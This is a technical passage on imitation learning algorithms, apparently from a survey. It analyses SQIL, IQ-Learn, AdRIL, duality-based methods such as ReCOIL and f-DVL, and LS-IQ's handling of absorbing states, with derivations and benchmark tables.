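The last term is constant. The middle term is a squared Bellman error with a target reward of 1/(2c), which is 1 when c is ½. So the positive reward in SQIL is a compromise between the likelihood, which favors large implied rewards on expert transitions, and the penalty, which favors small ones. On the learner's transitions there is only the penalty, so the target stays at 0. (A different c changes the target, which has the same effect on the policy as changing the entropy weight.)

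Reddy and colleagues set γ to 1, so the sum of the remaining bracketed term over an episode telescopes to V(s₀) − V(s_T), and they assume that the episode ends in an absorbing state of value zero. Regularized cloning therefore minimizes the SQIL loss plus V(s₀), the soft value of the start state. SQIL drops V(s₀) and, for γ below 1, also drops the values of the later states multiplied by 1 − γ. IQ-Learn keeps the start-state term, and with the χ² penalty the rest of its objective is also a regression toward a fixed reward.

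Reddy and colleagues describe the penalty as a sparsity prior, an assumption that the true reward is zero almost everywhere. That description fits Piot and colleagues' penalty on the absolute reward, which tends to make most rewards exactly zero. A squared penalty makes the loss smooth but doesn't have this effect, because it is smaller for many small rewards than for one large one. In the two-state example with "stay" and "go", the absolute penalty left one nonzero reward and the squared penalty left three. SQIL's labels are sparse, but the squared penalty in the derivation doesn't favor sparse rewards.

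The dropped term also matters when the learner can't act in the environment. SQIL then trains only on transitions with a reward of 1. If episodes don't end, a Q-function that equals (1 + γ log|A|)/(1 − γ) for every state and action has zero Bellman error, and its policy is uniformly random. Regularized cloning rules this solution out because it still includes the likelihood of the expert's actions. Offline SQIL can imitate the expert only if the network's initialization and training happen to lead to a better solution. This may be why Garg and colleagues found SQIL uncompetitive offline, though they don't report its scores or explain the result.

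### Tests with altered starting positions

In their main experiments, Reddy and colleagues trained the learner from starting positions that the demonstrations did not cover. In Car Racing, where the input is an image, the learner had 20 demonstrations in which the expert's car started parallel to the track, but its own car started at a right angle to it. In Lunar Lander, where the input is a short list of measurements, the learner had 100 demonstrations and started somewhere the expert had never been. The table gives the average score for Car Racing and the success rate for Lunar Lander.

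| Method | Car Racing, usual start | Car Racing, rotated start | Lunar Lander, usual start | Lunar Lander, new start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 698 | −45 | 93% | 7% |
| GAIL | −66 | −97 | 93% | 67% |
| SQIL | 704 | 375 | 88% | 89% |
| Expert | 704 | 480 | 89% | 93% |

From the usual starts, cloning did about as well as SQIL. From the rotated start, the cloned policy tended to drive straight into the grass, while SQIL learned to turn sharply, rejoin the track and then drive as the expert had.

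GAIL did no better than random actions in Car Racing even from the usual start, so that comparison mostly reflects how hard it is to train a discriminator on images. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021), a broader comparison of automatically tuned methods, also recommends considering non-adversarial methods first. On Lunar Lander, GAIL's result depends on the version used. The table uses a version that Reddy and colleagues corrected for a bias in how it treats the end of an episode. The original version succeeded 98% of the time from the new start because its bias favors ending the episode, and landing ends it.

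Reddy and colleagues also removed parts of SQIL on Lunar Lander. From the new start, the success rate fell from 89% to:

- 12% without the learner's transitions (λ = 0)
- 41% without information about next states (γ = 0)
- 47% when a random policy collected the transitions instead of the learner
- 66% when they restored V(s₀), which turns SQIL back into regularized cloning.

All of these versions scored between 82% and 89% from the usual start, so the learner's own experience accounts for most of SQIL's advantage. The last result is surprising because the derived loss includes V(s₀). One possible reason is that the term lowers the value of the demonstrations' start state, which makes a learner that starts elsewhere less likely to return there.

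The other experiments are less informative. With 20 demonstrations per game, SQIL outperformed cloning and the corrected version of GAIL on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, although the original GAIL did better on Breakout. On the MuJoCo humanoid and half-cheetah, SQIL outperformed cloning and roughly matched GAIL. But Reddy and colleagues took the MuJoCo scores for cloning and GAIL from another group's runs, and reported SQIL's score from its best ten consecutive training episodes. The Lunar Lander scores are also from the best 100 consecutive training episodes, so neither measure would show whether a policy improved and then got worse.

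### When the learner imitates well

A policy that gets worse late in training is the main concern with SQIL. Once the learner behaves like the expert, its own transitions look like demonstrations but still have a reward of 0. The same behavior then appears in the buffer with both labels, and the Q-function fits their average. If the learner's data has distribution ρ_L, the average reward for a state-action pair is

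ρ_E(s,a) / (ρ_E(s,a) + λρ_L(s,a)).

With λ = 1, this is the probability that a sample of the pair came from the expert, which equals one minus the output of an ideal GAIL discriminator. SQIL avoids training a classifier, but its effective reward still changes with the learner's behavior.

Reddy and colleagues acknowledge the decline and state that equal sampling keeps the effective reward for imitation at or above 1/(1 + λ), which is one half by default. This bound holds for any pair the learner visits no more often than the expert does. In the road example, halving the reward for following the road lowers the chance of returning to it from 67% to 57%.

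The decline hardly affected the tests with altered starts, because they did not use the default λ. Reddy and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for Car Racing and to one in a million for Lunar Lander, which keeps the effective reward for matched behavior at 0.99 or higher. Even the tiny weight in Lunar Lander was enough for the agent to learn the effects of its actions, since setting λ to zero ruined performance. The results therefore support constant rewards in a setting where samples with a reward of zero have very little weight relative to those with a reward of one.

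With the default λ, SQIL can miss the expert's policy even with unlimited data. In the earlier example, a single state has two actions, and the expert picks the first 90% of the time. If the learner did the same, both actions would have an effective reward of 0.5, so the soft-optimal policy would choose between them evenly. The learner instead settles on picking the first action about 60% of the time, compared with 83% for IQ-Learn. Lowering the entropy weight to 0.01 raises SQIL's figure to 89%. The problem is smaller with a deterministic expert, because the action the expert never takes always has a reward of 0.

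*Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives two definitions of successful imitation. One requires the learner's expected reward per step to be within ε of the expert's for every reward function with values between 0 and 1. The other requires the total variation distance between their state-action distributions to be small. In the single-state example, the total variation distance is 0.3, as is the gap in expected reward when only the first action is rewarded. Reddy and colleagues had no proof that SQIL matches the expert's occupancy measure in the limit of infinite demonstrations, and the example shows that it can fail to do so with the default settings.

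Garg and colleagues object that SQIL has no unique convergence point. The reward for a state-action pair depends on whether the sample came from the expert or the learner, so the solution shifts from batch to batch, which can make training unstable near convergence. They also found SQIL uncompetitive on MuJoCo with one demonstration, again without giving scores. On the hopper, SQIL's implied rewards correlated at 0.72 with the true rewards, compared with 0.90 for GAIL and 0.99 for IQ-Learn.

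*Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (2020) tests SQIL's stability on simple control tasks. After tuning each method, the researchers retrained it with ten random seeds for twice as long as during tuning. SQIL's performance dropped at times, most severely with continuous actions, and it was even less stable on MuJoCo. They attribute this instability to the decline in effective reward, and point out that people who use imitation in practice usually have no true reward for deciding when to stop training. Reddy and colleagues suggest stopping when the Bellman error reaches its minimum, which requires no true reward, but they tested this with only two random seeds.

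### Variants that adjust the reward

Two other groups developed constant-reward methods at about the same time as SQIL. According to Reddy and colleagues, Sasaki and colleagues derived theirs from a different form of the inverse reinforcement learning objective, and Wang and colleagues derived theirs from estimates of which state-action pairs the expert's policy covers. D2-Imitation, described in the previous section, uses a classifier to select which of the learner's transitions get a reward of 1, so it avoids giving successful imitation a reward of 0.

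AdRIL, which Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) propose in *Of Moments and Matching*, changes the rewards as the learner's data accumulates. The starting point is that if no function in a class that contains the true reward can distinguish the learner's average behavior from the expert's, the two must earn the same return. GAIL trains a network to find such a function. AdRIL computes it from the data in three steps:

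1. Run the current policy and add its transitions to those from all earlier rounds.
2. Set the cost of each state-action pair to its average frequency in the learner's data minus its frequency in the demonstrations.
3. Train the policy on this cost with entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, and repeat.

If no state occurs twice, as is typical with continuous states, each expert transition gets a reward of 1 and, after k rounds, each stored learner transition gets a reward proportional to −1/k. The penalty per transition shrinks as the number of stored transitions grows, which keeps the total penalty constant. Where the learner matches the expert, these rewards cancel on average, whereas SQIL's rewards average one half at the default λ.

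Swamy and colleagues call SQIL a degenerate case of AdRIL that never updates its reward, which removes the guarantee on solution quality. For AdRIL's type of objective, they prove that a policy within ε of the best solution falls short of the expert by an amount that grows as εT over T steps. The corresponding bound for cloning and ValueDICE grows as εT². But a policy that close to the best solution is harder to find. In a tree-shaped environment with |A| actions per step, a deterministic learner has to search among |A|^T trajectories, while cloning chooses among |A| actions at each of T points. The proof that an algorithm can find such a policy efficiently assumes finitely many states and a solver for the inner problem.

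Swamy and colleagues tested AdRIL on two robots in the PyBullet simulator, with five demonstrations for the half-cheetah and 20 for the ant. Over 500,000 environment steps and five runs, AdRIL outperformed GAIL on both robots, and its performance did not collapse as SQIL's did. They wrote their own version of SQIL, with advice from its developers. With 25 demonstrations, cloning alone scored 2,083 on the half-cheetah and 2,526 on the ant, while the expert scored 2,154 and 2,585. Environment access therefore mainly reduced the number of demonstrations needed, most clearly on the half-cheetah. AdRIL required careful tuning of how often it recomputes the reward. Swamy and colleagues tried six intervals between 1,250 and 50,000 steps and kept the shortest, which gave the most stable training.

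## Convex duality as a common derivation

ValueDICE, SMODICE and IQ-Learn start from different arguments, but their training losses look alike. Each method adjusts a value function using start states and recorded transitions. In *Dual RL*, Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues (2023) derive many such methods, as well as several offline reinforcement learning methods, from one optimization problem. They credit Manne (1960) with the linear program behind it and Nachum and Dai (2020) with the general duality framework.

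### Reinforcement learning as a convex program

Let μ be a fixed reference distribution over state-action pairs, such as the distribution of a dataset. The problem is

max over π of E_ρ[r] − αD_f(ρ ‖ μ),

where ρ is the learner's occupancy measure and α > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. In offline reinforcement learning, the penalty keeps the policy near situations for which data exist.

The problem is awkward as a function of π, because changing the policy in one state affects all later visits. But it is a convex program in ρ, because the average reward is linear in ρ, the divergence is convex, and the conservation law is a set of linear equations.

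We can write these equations in two ways. For a given policy, there is one equation per state-action pair:

ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) [(1 − γ)p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s̃,ã} P(s|s̃,ã) ρ(s̃,ã)].

For a fixed policy π, only one ρ satisfies all the flow constraints, so choosing the policy remains a separate, outer problem. Summing the constraints over actions leaves one equation per state and eliminates π, so the search over non-negative ρ covers every policy at once.

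### The two duals

For the first version, attach a Lagrange multiplier Q(s,a) to each pair's equation and collect the terms that contain ρ. The problem becomes

max over π, min over Q, max over ρ of (1 − γ)E[Q(s₀,a₀)] + E_ρ[δ(s,a)] − αD_f(ρ ‖ μ),

with δ(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Q(s',a')] − Q(s,a). The next pair's multiplier appears in δ because every visit to (s,a) passes a share γ of its weight on to the pairs that follow. The maximum over ρ is a convex conjugate, which gives the Q-form:

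max over π, min over Q of (1 − γ)E[Q(s₀,a₀)] + αE_μ[f⋆(δ(s,a)/α)].

The same steps with one multiplier V(s) per state give the V-form:

min over V of (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] + αE_μ[f₊⋆(e(s,a)/α)], with e(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s).

Here f₊⋆(y) is the maximum of xy − f(x) over non-negative x, since ρ/μ can't be negative. The Q-form doesn't need this restriction because its equations already determine ρ.

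Neither form contains an average over the learner's visits. The V-form also has no policy, so a second step has to recover it, usually behavior cloning with weights ρ/μ, as in SMODICE.

### Why the multipliers are values

At the best ρ, the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to each ρ(s,a) is zero. This gives δ(s,a) = αf'(ρ/μ), or

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) − αf'(ρ(s,a)/μ(s,a)) + γE[Q(s',a')].

This is the Bellman equation for π with a modified reward, so the multiplier is a Q-function. The modification lowers the reward of state-action pairs that the learner visits too often relative to μ. As α goes to zero, Q becomes the ordinary Q-function of π.

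The multipliers can also be read in economic terms, where each one measures how much the optimum would rise if slightly more weight entered at its constraint. Extra weight at a state-action pair moves through the environment and collects rewards along the way, so the pair's multiplier is its Q-value, which adds up those rewards. Adding an entropy bonus to the original problem replaces Q with the soft Q-function.

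### The χ² case

With the χ² conjugate, f⋆(y) = y + y²/4, the Q-form becomes

(1 − γ)E[Q(s₀,a₀)] + E_μ[δ] + (1/4α)E_μ[δ²].

If μ is itself a valid occupancy measure, the flow identity combines the start-state term with the next-state term inside E_μ[δ]. Apart from a constant, what remains is

E_μ[Σ_a' π(a'|s)Q(s,a') − Q(s,a)] + (1/4α)E_μ[δ²].

Minimizing the first part raises the Q-values of recorded actions relative to those of actions the policy would choose. The second part is a squared Bellman error.

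In the V-form, the χ² penalty gives each recorded pair the cloning weight max(0, 1 + e(s,a)/(2α)). Suppose a single state has two actions that both lead back to it, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the dataset contains them equally often. With γ = 0.5 and α = 1, the solution is V = 1, so e is 0.5 for the better action and −0.5 for the worse one. The weights are then 1.25 and 0.75, and the policy takes the better action 62.5% of the time.

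With α = 0.1, V rises to 1.6, the weights become 2 and 0, and the policy always takes the better action. Without the restriction to non-negative ratios, the weights would be 3.5 and −1.5, which no policy can produce. Sikchi and colleagues point out that SMODICE's derivation omits this restriction.

### Which choices give which method

If we set the reward to zero and use the expert's distribution ρ_E as the reference, only the divergence D_f(ρ ‖ ρ_E) remains, and the program becomes an imitation learning problem. With soft values and the sign reversed, its Q-form is IQ-Learn's objective. The function φ(x) that Garg and colleagues apply to rewards equals −f⋆(−x). They derived the objective by substituting Q for the reward, whereas here Q is a Lagrange multiplier and there is no reward model.

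Sikchi and colleagues don't include ValueDICE in their classification, but it fits. For the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, f⋆(y) = exp(y − 1). Adding a constant to Q changes both terms of the Q-form, and choosing the best constant turns E_ρE[exp(δ − 1)] into log E_ρE[exp δ]. This gives ValueDICE's objective with Q = −ν.

Keeping the task's reward and using logged data as the reference gives offline reinforcement learning. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) penalizes high Q-values for actions missing from the data. Extreme Q-learning (XQL) fits state values with an exponential loss motivated by the statistics of extreme values. OptiDICE estimates occupancy ratios.

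The last column of the table gives the type of gradient each method uses for its updates. A full gradient accounts for how a change in the network alters the values of both the current state and the next state, while a semi-gradient treats the next state's value as fixed.

| Method | Reward | Reference | Divergence | Form | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueDICE | 0 | expert | reverse KL | Q | not classified |
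| IQ-Learn | 0 | expert | any, usually χ² | Q | semi |
| OPOLO | log(ρ_E/ρ_D) | dataset | reverse KL | Q | semi |
| SMODICE | log(ρ_E/ρ_D) | dataset | KL or χ² | V | full |
| CQL | task reward | dataset | χ² | Q | semi |
| XQL | task reward | dataset | reverse KL | V | semi |
| OptiDICE | task reward | dataset | any | V | full |
| f-DVL | task reward | dataset | total variation or χ² | V | semi |
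| ReCOIL | 0 | expert and dataset mixed | any, usually χ² | Q | full in theory, semi in practice |

OPOLO is an imitation method that uses extra data. Sikchi and colleagues introduced ReCOIL and f-DVL. They describe XQL as OptiDICE with a semi-gradient and CQL as an offline version of AlgaeDICE, an earlier online method. The scheme does not cover supervised methods such as decision transformers because their losses have no term for the expected return.

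The table also has an empty cell for the V-form with zero reward and the expert as reference. Sikchi and colleagues call this method IV-Learn but do not test it. It would probably add nothing to cloning. A learner that matches the expert has zero divergence, so V = 0 is already an optimal solution, and it makes every cloning weight 1.

### CQL with zero rewards

Garg and colleagues observed that IQ-Learn's offline χ² loss matches CQL's loss with zero rewards. Duality explains the match by showing that both are the simplified χ² objective with zero reward, the expert as the reference, and soft values.

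CQL and IQ-Learn use the term E_ρE[V(s) − Q(s,a)] for different purposes. A Q-function trained on logged data tends to overrate actions missing from the data, and CQL uses the term to correct this. In IQ-Learn, the term is the cloning loss. If all rewards are zero, nothing else in CQL's loss favors one action over another, so CQL copies whoever produced the data. This amounts to imitating the expert when the data are expert demonstrations, but CQL would also copy the poor behavior in a dataset of mixed quality.

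The match also holds only offline. Garg and colleagues note that the simplification no longer applies when IQ-Learn estimates the start-state term from a replay buffer. The next-state values under the buffer's distribution then do not cancel those under the expert's.

### One objective, two solutions

Sikchi and colleagues prove the link to CQL only for semi-gradient updates. This condition changes the solution as well as the path to it. For a fixed policy and the χ² penalty, the full gradient of the simplified objective is zero when

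δ(s,a) = 2α(ρ(s,a)/μ(s,a) − 1).

The semi-gradient is zero when

δ(s,a) = 2α(π(a|s)/π_μ(a|s) − 1),

where π_μ(a|s) is the frequency of action a among the recorded actions in state s. The full gradient therefore penalizes differences in where the learner goes, while the semi-gradient penalizes only differences in how it acts once it is there.

Suppose the learner starts in a state where it can go left or right, and each action leads to its own absorbing state. The expert goes left 80% of the time and the learner 50%. With zero reward, α = 1 and γ = 0.5, the two solutions are:

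| | Full gradient | Semi-gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Q for going left | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Q for going right | −6 | −3 |
| Value of the left state | 1.5 | 0 |
| Value of the right state | −6 | 0 |

Both solutions favor going left. But the learner visits the right-hand state too often, and only the full gradient gives that state a low value as a result. Each absorbing state has a single action, so the semi-gradient detects no mismatch there. In a longer task, a learner trained with semi-gradients would have less reason to avoid earlier actions that lead toward the right-hand state.

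Taking a semi-gradient before or after the flow identity combines the terms also gives different algorithms, even though the two expressions are equal. Before the terms are combined, the semi-gradient would drop γE_μ[Q(s',a')] and push Q-values down only at the start states, whereas afterwards it pushes them down at every recorded state.

An advertised benefit of duality is that the dataset can give the same policy update as fresh data would, and this also depends on the full gradient. When Q is optimal for the current policy, the derivative of f⋆ at δ/α equals ρ/μ, and weighting by this ratio turns averages over the dataset into averages over the learner's own visits. CQL instead improves the policy at the states in the dataset.

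Semi-gradients have an advantage when next states are random. With the χ² penalty, the semi-gradient with respect to Q is linear in the next state's value, so a single transition gives an unbiased estimate. The full gradient multiplies two quantities that depend on the same random next state, which produces IQ-Learn's variance penalty.

Sikchi and colleagues tested dual methods in practice by adding 1,000 expert or human transitions to the replay buffer at the start of online training. The extra data helped soft actor-critic on the hopper task, which has few action dimensions. In tasks with more action dimensions, soft actor-critic overestimated Q-values and became unstable, while AlgaeDICE benefited. They attribute the difference to the corrected policy update, but their own classification lists AlgaeDICE as a semi-gradient method, for which the correction doesn't follow.

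### The coverage assumption

With the expert as reference, the program cannot use additional data of unknown quality. SMODICE, DemoDICE and OPOLO use such data by splitting KL(ρ ‖ ρ_E) into the reward log(ρ_E/ρ_D) and the penalty KL(ρ ‖ ρ_D). The split works because the logarithm of a product is a sum, so it is specific to the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

It also requires the dataset to include everything the expert does. If the expert visits a pair that the dataset lacks, the reward log(ρ_E/ρ_D) is infinite there. Thin coverage is also a problem, because a classifier that has to distinguish one demonstration from a million mostly bad transitions can learn to separate them almost perfectly. Its estimate of the log ratio then becomes extreme, and policy training amplifies the error.

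ReCOIL avoids the ratio by matching two mixtures:

min over π of D_f(βρ + (1 − β)ρ_D ‖ βρ_E + (1 − β)ρ_D), with β between 0 and 1.

ValueDICE mixes in replay data the same way, and ReCOIL extends the idea to any f-divergence. For both, the exact minimum is still ρ = ρ_E, but the mixing can hide deviations from the expert.

For the χ²-divergence, the dual of this problem is

max over π, min over Q of β(1 − γ)E[Q(s₀,a₀)] − βE_ρE[r̂(s,a)] + ¼E_mix[r̂(s,a)²],

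where r̂(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[Q(s',a')] is the implied reward and E_mix averages over the mixture of expert and dataset. No classifier appears. The extra data enter only through the squared term, which pulls their implied rewards toward zero, much as SQIL does with its labels. A state from which the learner can reach the expert's path then inherits some of the path's value.

The formula helps justify the online version of IQ-Learn, which Sikchi and colleagues call unprincipled because it applies the reward penalty to replay data, although IQ-Learn's derivation allows only expert data. Without the entropy term, IQ-Learn's modified χ² objective is the same as ReCOIL's with the replay buffer as the extra dataset. ReCOIL's derivation therefore covers the modification, except that it assumes a fixed dataset and a replay buffer keeps changing.

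Sikchi and colleagues also give a performance bound for the V-form of ReCOIL. If the learner spends at most a fraction δ₀ of its time outside the combined data, its return falls short of the best such policy by at most (4/(1 − γ))√(2δ₀R_max/κ), where R_max is the largest implied reward and κ measures the curvature of the objective in V. The corresponding bound for IQ-Learn lacks the factor δ₀. This comparison is weak support for ReCOIL because the proof lets β approach 1, where the extra data lose their weight. The proof also requires κ to be positive, but when ρ sums to 1, adding a constant to V leaves the objective unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero.

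### ReCOIL in practice

The version of ReCOIL that Sikchi and colleagues tested differs considerably from the derived objective. They replaced the start states with states from the dataset and used semi-gradients. To avoid choosing actions absent from the data, they estimated the best Q-value in each state with XQL's exponential loss and then trained the policy by weighted behavior cloning. Q-values still grew without limit, so they pulled the expert's Q-values toward a fixed target of 200.

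In the experiments, each method received one expert demonstration and a larger dataset from the D4RL benchmark. For the walking robots, this dataset contained about a million transitions from a random or mediocre policy, plus 200 or 30 unlabeled expert trajectories. For a robotic hand, it contained human demonstrations or data from a policy cloned from them, plus 30 expert trajectories. The table shows selected normalized returns, averaged over seven seeds.

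| Extra data | Task | SMODICE | Cloning on all data | IQ-Learn | ReCOIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random + 200 expert | Hopper | 102 | 6 | 2 | 108 | 111 |
| Random + 30 expert | Hopper | 60 | 3 | 1 | 98 | 111 |
| Random + 30 expert | Half-cheetah | 2 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 89 |
| Random + 30 expert | Walker | 107 | 1 | 0 | 83 | 107 |
| Medium + 200 expert | Walker | 3 | 73 | 59 | 109 | 107 |
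| Cloned + 30 expert | Hammer | 0 | 5 | 0 | 96 | 126 |
| Human + 30 expert | Hammer | 0 | 123 | 5 | 125 | 126 |

ReCOIL scored higher than SMODICE in 13 of the 16 walking-robot settings and in all ten manipulation settings. SMODICE did well with 200 expert trajectories among random data, where a classifier has an easier task, but performed much worse on three of the four robots with only 30 expert trajectories. On the hammer task, SMODICE performed nearly the same actions as the expert but gripped the hammer too loosely and could not recover.

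Some of the largest gaps reflect poor results from the other methods rather than a large gain from ReCOIL. With human data, plain cloning on the whole dataset came close to ReCOIL on three of the four hand tasks, while SMODICE scored near zero on all four. IQ-Learn's scores are also hard to interpret. On the walker they range from 0.4 to 73 depending on the extra dataset, although offline IQ-Learn should use only the demonstration, so it probably received the extra data in some form.

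A smaller experiment tests the coverage argument more directly. The learner moves from a start state to one of five absorbing states, and the task is to infer how often a policy visits each one. ReCOIL's optimal Q-function determines the ratio of the two mixtures, from which one can solve for ρ. Its estimates were exact when the dataset covered the policy's visits, while those of IQ-Learn and a modified SMODICE were not. In a grid world with incomplete data, ReCOIL's estimates were approximate but closer than the others.

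### f-DVL and the shape of the loss

In offline reinforcement learning, Sikchi and colleagues used the dual view to address XQL's unstable training. XQL trains Q(s,a) to predict r + γV(s'), which averages over random next states. It then holds Q fixed and updates V. Sikchi and colleagues write this second step as

min over V of (1 − λ)E_μ[V(s)] + λE_μ[g(Q(s,a) − V(s))],

where g comes from the conjugate of the divergence and λ, between 0 and 1, replaces the penalty weight α. As λ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the highest Q-value among the recorded actions, so the method never evaluates an action that the data lack.

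XQL uses g(y) = exp(y − 1). The proposed alternative, f-DVL, uses max(y, 0) for total variation or max(y + y²/4, 0) for χ². If Q exceeds V by 10, the loss is about 8,100 for XQL, compared with 35 for χ² and 10 for total variation. A few states with underestimated values can therefore dominate XQL's updates.

With total variation, V(s) is a quantile of the recorded actions' Q-values, because the derivative is zero when a fraction (1 − λ)/λ of them are above V(s). Sikchi and colleagues used λ = 0.7 for walking robots and 0.8 elsewhere. These values correspond to the 57th and 75th percentiles, neither of which is close to the maximum.

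Averaging their results over each group of tasks gives the following normalized returns. IQL (implicit Q-learning) is an earlier method that also estimates the maximum from recorded actions.

| Tasks | CQL | IQL | XQL, as published | XQL, rerun | f-DVL, χ² | f-DVL, total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots (9) | 78 | 77 | 81 | 77 | 76 | 78 |
| Ant in a maze (6) | 51 | 63 | 64 | 29 | 53 | 58 |
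| Kitchen manipulation (3) | 48 | 53 | 67 | 49 | 60 | 61 |

The published XQL figures use the best average return during training, while the rerun uses the return after a million updates. The large drop in the mazes fits the stability explanation, since XQL often crashed there and f-DVL did not. IQL remained ahead in the mazes, however, and all the methods were about equal on the walking robots. So the evidence supports the claim that f-DVL is a more stable version of XQL, but not that it is a better method in general.

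Choosing a divergence still leaves open details that affect performance. The exact χ² conjugate has a minimum of −1, but Sikchi and colleagues set the minimum to 0 because they found this worked better. The exact version had a return of 79 instead of 63 on one hopper dataset, but 48 instead of 59 on a kitchen task. Over the 12 tasks for which they report both versions, the exact one averaged about one point higher.

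### References that move

Sikchi and colleagues' framework assumes a fixed reference. *Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (2022) instead uses the learner's previous occupancy measure as the reference and updates it every round. Its objective uses the cost weights that best separate the learner's average features from the expert's, and adds two penalties, each with its own step size. One penalty is a divergence between the new and previous occupancy measures, and the other measures the difference between the new and previous policies.

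This program contains two copies of the occupancy measure, constrained to match, so its dual has both Q and V as unknowns. Sikchi and colleagues group it with logistic Q-learning, which has the same structure but a known reward. A moving reference limits the size of each step without tying the final policy to a particular dataset, because both penalties vanish once the learner stops changing. O-NAIL's penalty on departures from the previous policy has a similar purpose.

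SPOIL, from 2025, also fits the scheme. Its objective is the Q-form with zero reward, the expert as reference and f⋆(y) = y, the same expression that Sikchi and colleagues obtain for total variation. That function places no limit on Q, so SPOIL must restrict Q to a bounded class. Sikchi and colleagues show that the gradient of this expression matches that of implicit behavioral cloning, which trains a model to score the expert's action above sampled alternatives. SPOIL's performance guarantee depends on how it alternates between updating Q and the policy, which the shared objective does not determine.

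## Unstable training, absorbing states and the choice of regularizer

In their MuJoCo experiments, Garg and colleagues extended IQ-Learn's reward penalty to the learner's data because the version they had derived was unstable with continuous actions. They did not work out what the new objective minimizes or whether the policy update still suits it. In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) answer both questions, argue that IQ-Learn mishandles the ends of episodes, and propose a modified method, least squares inverse Q-learning (LS-IQ).

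### The distance behind the mixed penalty

With equal weight on expert and learner data, the penalty is

ψ(r) = (c/2)E_ρE[r²] + (c/2)E_ρ[r²],

where c sets its strength. The reward at a single state-action pair then enters the maximum-entropy objective only through ρ_E(r − cr²/2) − ρ(r + cr²/2). Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives the best reward for the current policy:

r(s,a) = (1/c) × (ρ_E − ρ)/(ρ_E + ρ).

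The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so the reward stays within ±1/c whatever the learner does. The expert-only penalty, cE_ρE[r²], sets no lower limit on the reward. If c is ¼ and the learner spends half its time on a state-action pair where the expert spends 1%, the reward there is −98 under the expert-only penalty and −3.8 under the mixed penalty.

Substituting the best reward back into the objective gives 1/c times χ²(ρ_E ‖ ½ρ_E + ½ρ), the divergence between the expert and an even mixture of expert and learner. This divergence is at most 1, which it reaches when the expert and the learner have no state-action pairs in common. (Al-Hafez and colleagues state a maximum of ½ in their main text, but the proof in their appendix gives 1.) The original χ²-divergence has no maximum. However, the bounded version doesn't distinguish a learner that narrowly misses the expert's state-action pairs from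 one that is far from them, so early progress depends on the network generalizing between similar states.

Completing the square turns the objective into a regression. For a fixed policy, the best Q-function minimizes

E_ρE[(r̂ − 1/c)²] + E_ρ[(r̂ + 1/c)²], with r̂ = Q(s,a) − γE[V^π(s')].

This is a squared Bellman error with a fixed reward of r_max = 1/c for expert transitions and r_min = −1/c for the learner's. SQIL's loss has the same form, with rewards of 1 and 0. If c is 2, the LS-IQ rewards are ½ and −½, which are SQIL's minus ½. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't affect the policy in a task that never ends, so without a corrected policy update the two methods have the same solution in such tasks. In the earlier example, where the expert takes the first of two actions 90% of the time, both learners take it about 60% of the time. If c is 0.5, the LS-IQ rewards are 2 and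 −2, and the LS-IQ learner takes the first action 74% of the time.

The regression form also justifies IQ-Learn's target networks, which had no role in its derivation. Using them amounts to following a semi-gradient instead of the full gradient. This does not change the solution if the data cover every state-action pair and each pair has its own Q-value, because both gradients are then zero only when every implied reward equals the average of the fixed rewards for its pair.

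### Correcting the policy update

The mixed penalty includes an average over the learner's own visits, so changing the policy also changes the penalty. For a fixed reward, the best policy maximizes

E_ρ[r + (c/2)r²] + H(π).

IQ-Learn's policy update leaves out the quadratic term, so it does not solve the modified problem. Al-Hafez and colleagues add a regularization critic, a network that estimates the discounted sum of future squared rewards. They multiply its output by c/2 and add the result to the soft Q-function before computing the policy.

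The correction matters most when the learner is far from the expert. At c = 0.5, a pair that the expert never visits has a reward of −2, and the quadratic term raises this to −1. When the learner matches the expert exactly, every reward is zero, and so is the correction. In the two-action example, the correct update lowers the probability of the first action from 74% to 72%. This moves the learner slightly further from the expert because the objective also rewards entropy.

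### Rewards after the end of an episode

In the theory, an episode that ends early continues forever in an absorbing state, which has a reward of its own. A simulator stops recording at that point, so the algorithm has to supply the missing value, which IQ-Learn sets to zero.

Suppose a walking robot falls, each of the learner's transitions has a reward of r_min = −1, and γ is 0.99. If the terminal value is zero, the Q-target for the transition into the fall is −1. If the absorbing state instead gives a reward of −1 at every step, its value is −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, and the target is −1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −100.

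The choice of terminal value can reverse what the robot learns. Early in training, almost nothing it does resembles the expert, so nearly every step gives a reward of −1. With a terminal value of zero, the return is about −1 for falling now, −10.5 for falling after ten more steps, and −100 for walking badly forever. The robot does best by falling immediately, an example of termination bias. With a terminal value of −100, a fall is as bad as never resembling the expert again, so the robot can do better by staying up and improving.

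Survival bias, the opposite error, occurs when rewards are never negative. Under SQIL's rewards of 1 and 0, ending the episode with a terminal value of zero is never better than continuing. This helps a robot that should stay upright, but it can discourage a learner from finishing a task that the expert completes quickly. Al-Hafez and colleagues credit DAC's developers with identifying this reward bias in adversarial imitation.

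Both biases arise because the algorithm fixes the terminal value at zero, which lets the general level of the rewards influence when the learner ends an episode. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the policy unchanged only if the absorbing state's reward changes too.

LS-IQ calculates the terminal value as r_A/(1 − γ), where r_A is r_max if the expert reached the absorbing state and r_min if the learner did. In the example, the same final state has a value of 100 in the expert's data and −100 in the learner's. If both reach it equally often, the two values average to zero, as they should when the learner matches the expert.

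Al-Hafez and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task in which a point must move to a goal area in the middle of a square. Entering a red area ends the episode, and the expert never goes there. The learner did not reach the goal consistently with IQ-Learn's terminal value of zero, but it solved the task with the calculated terminal value.

### Keeping Q-values in range

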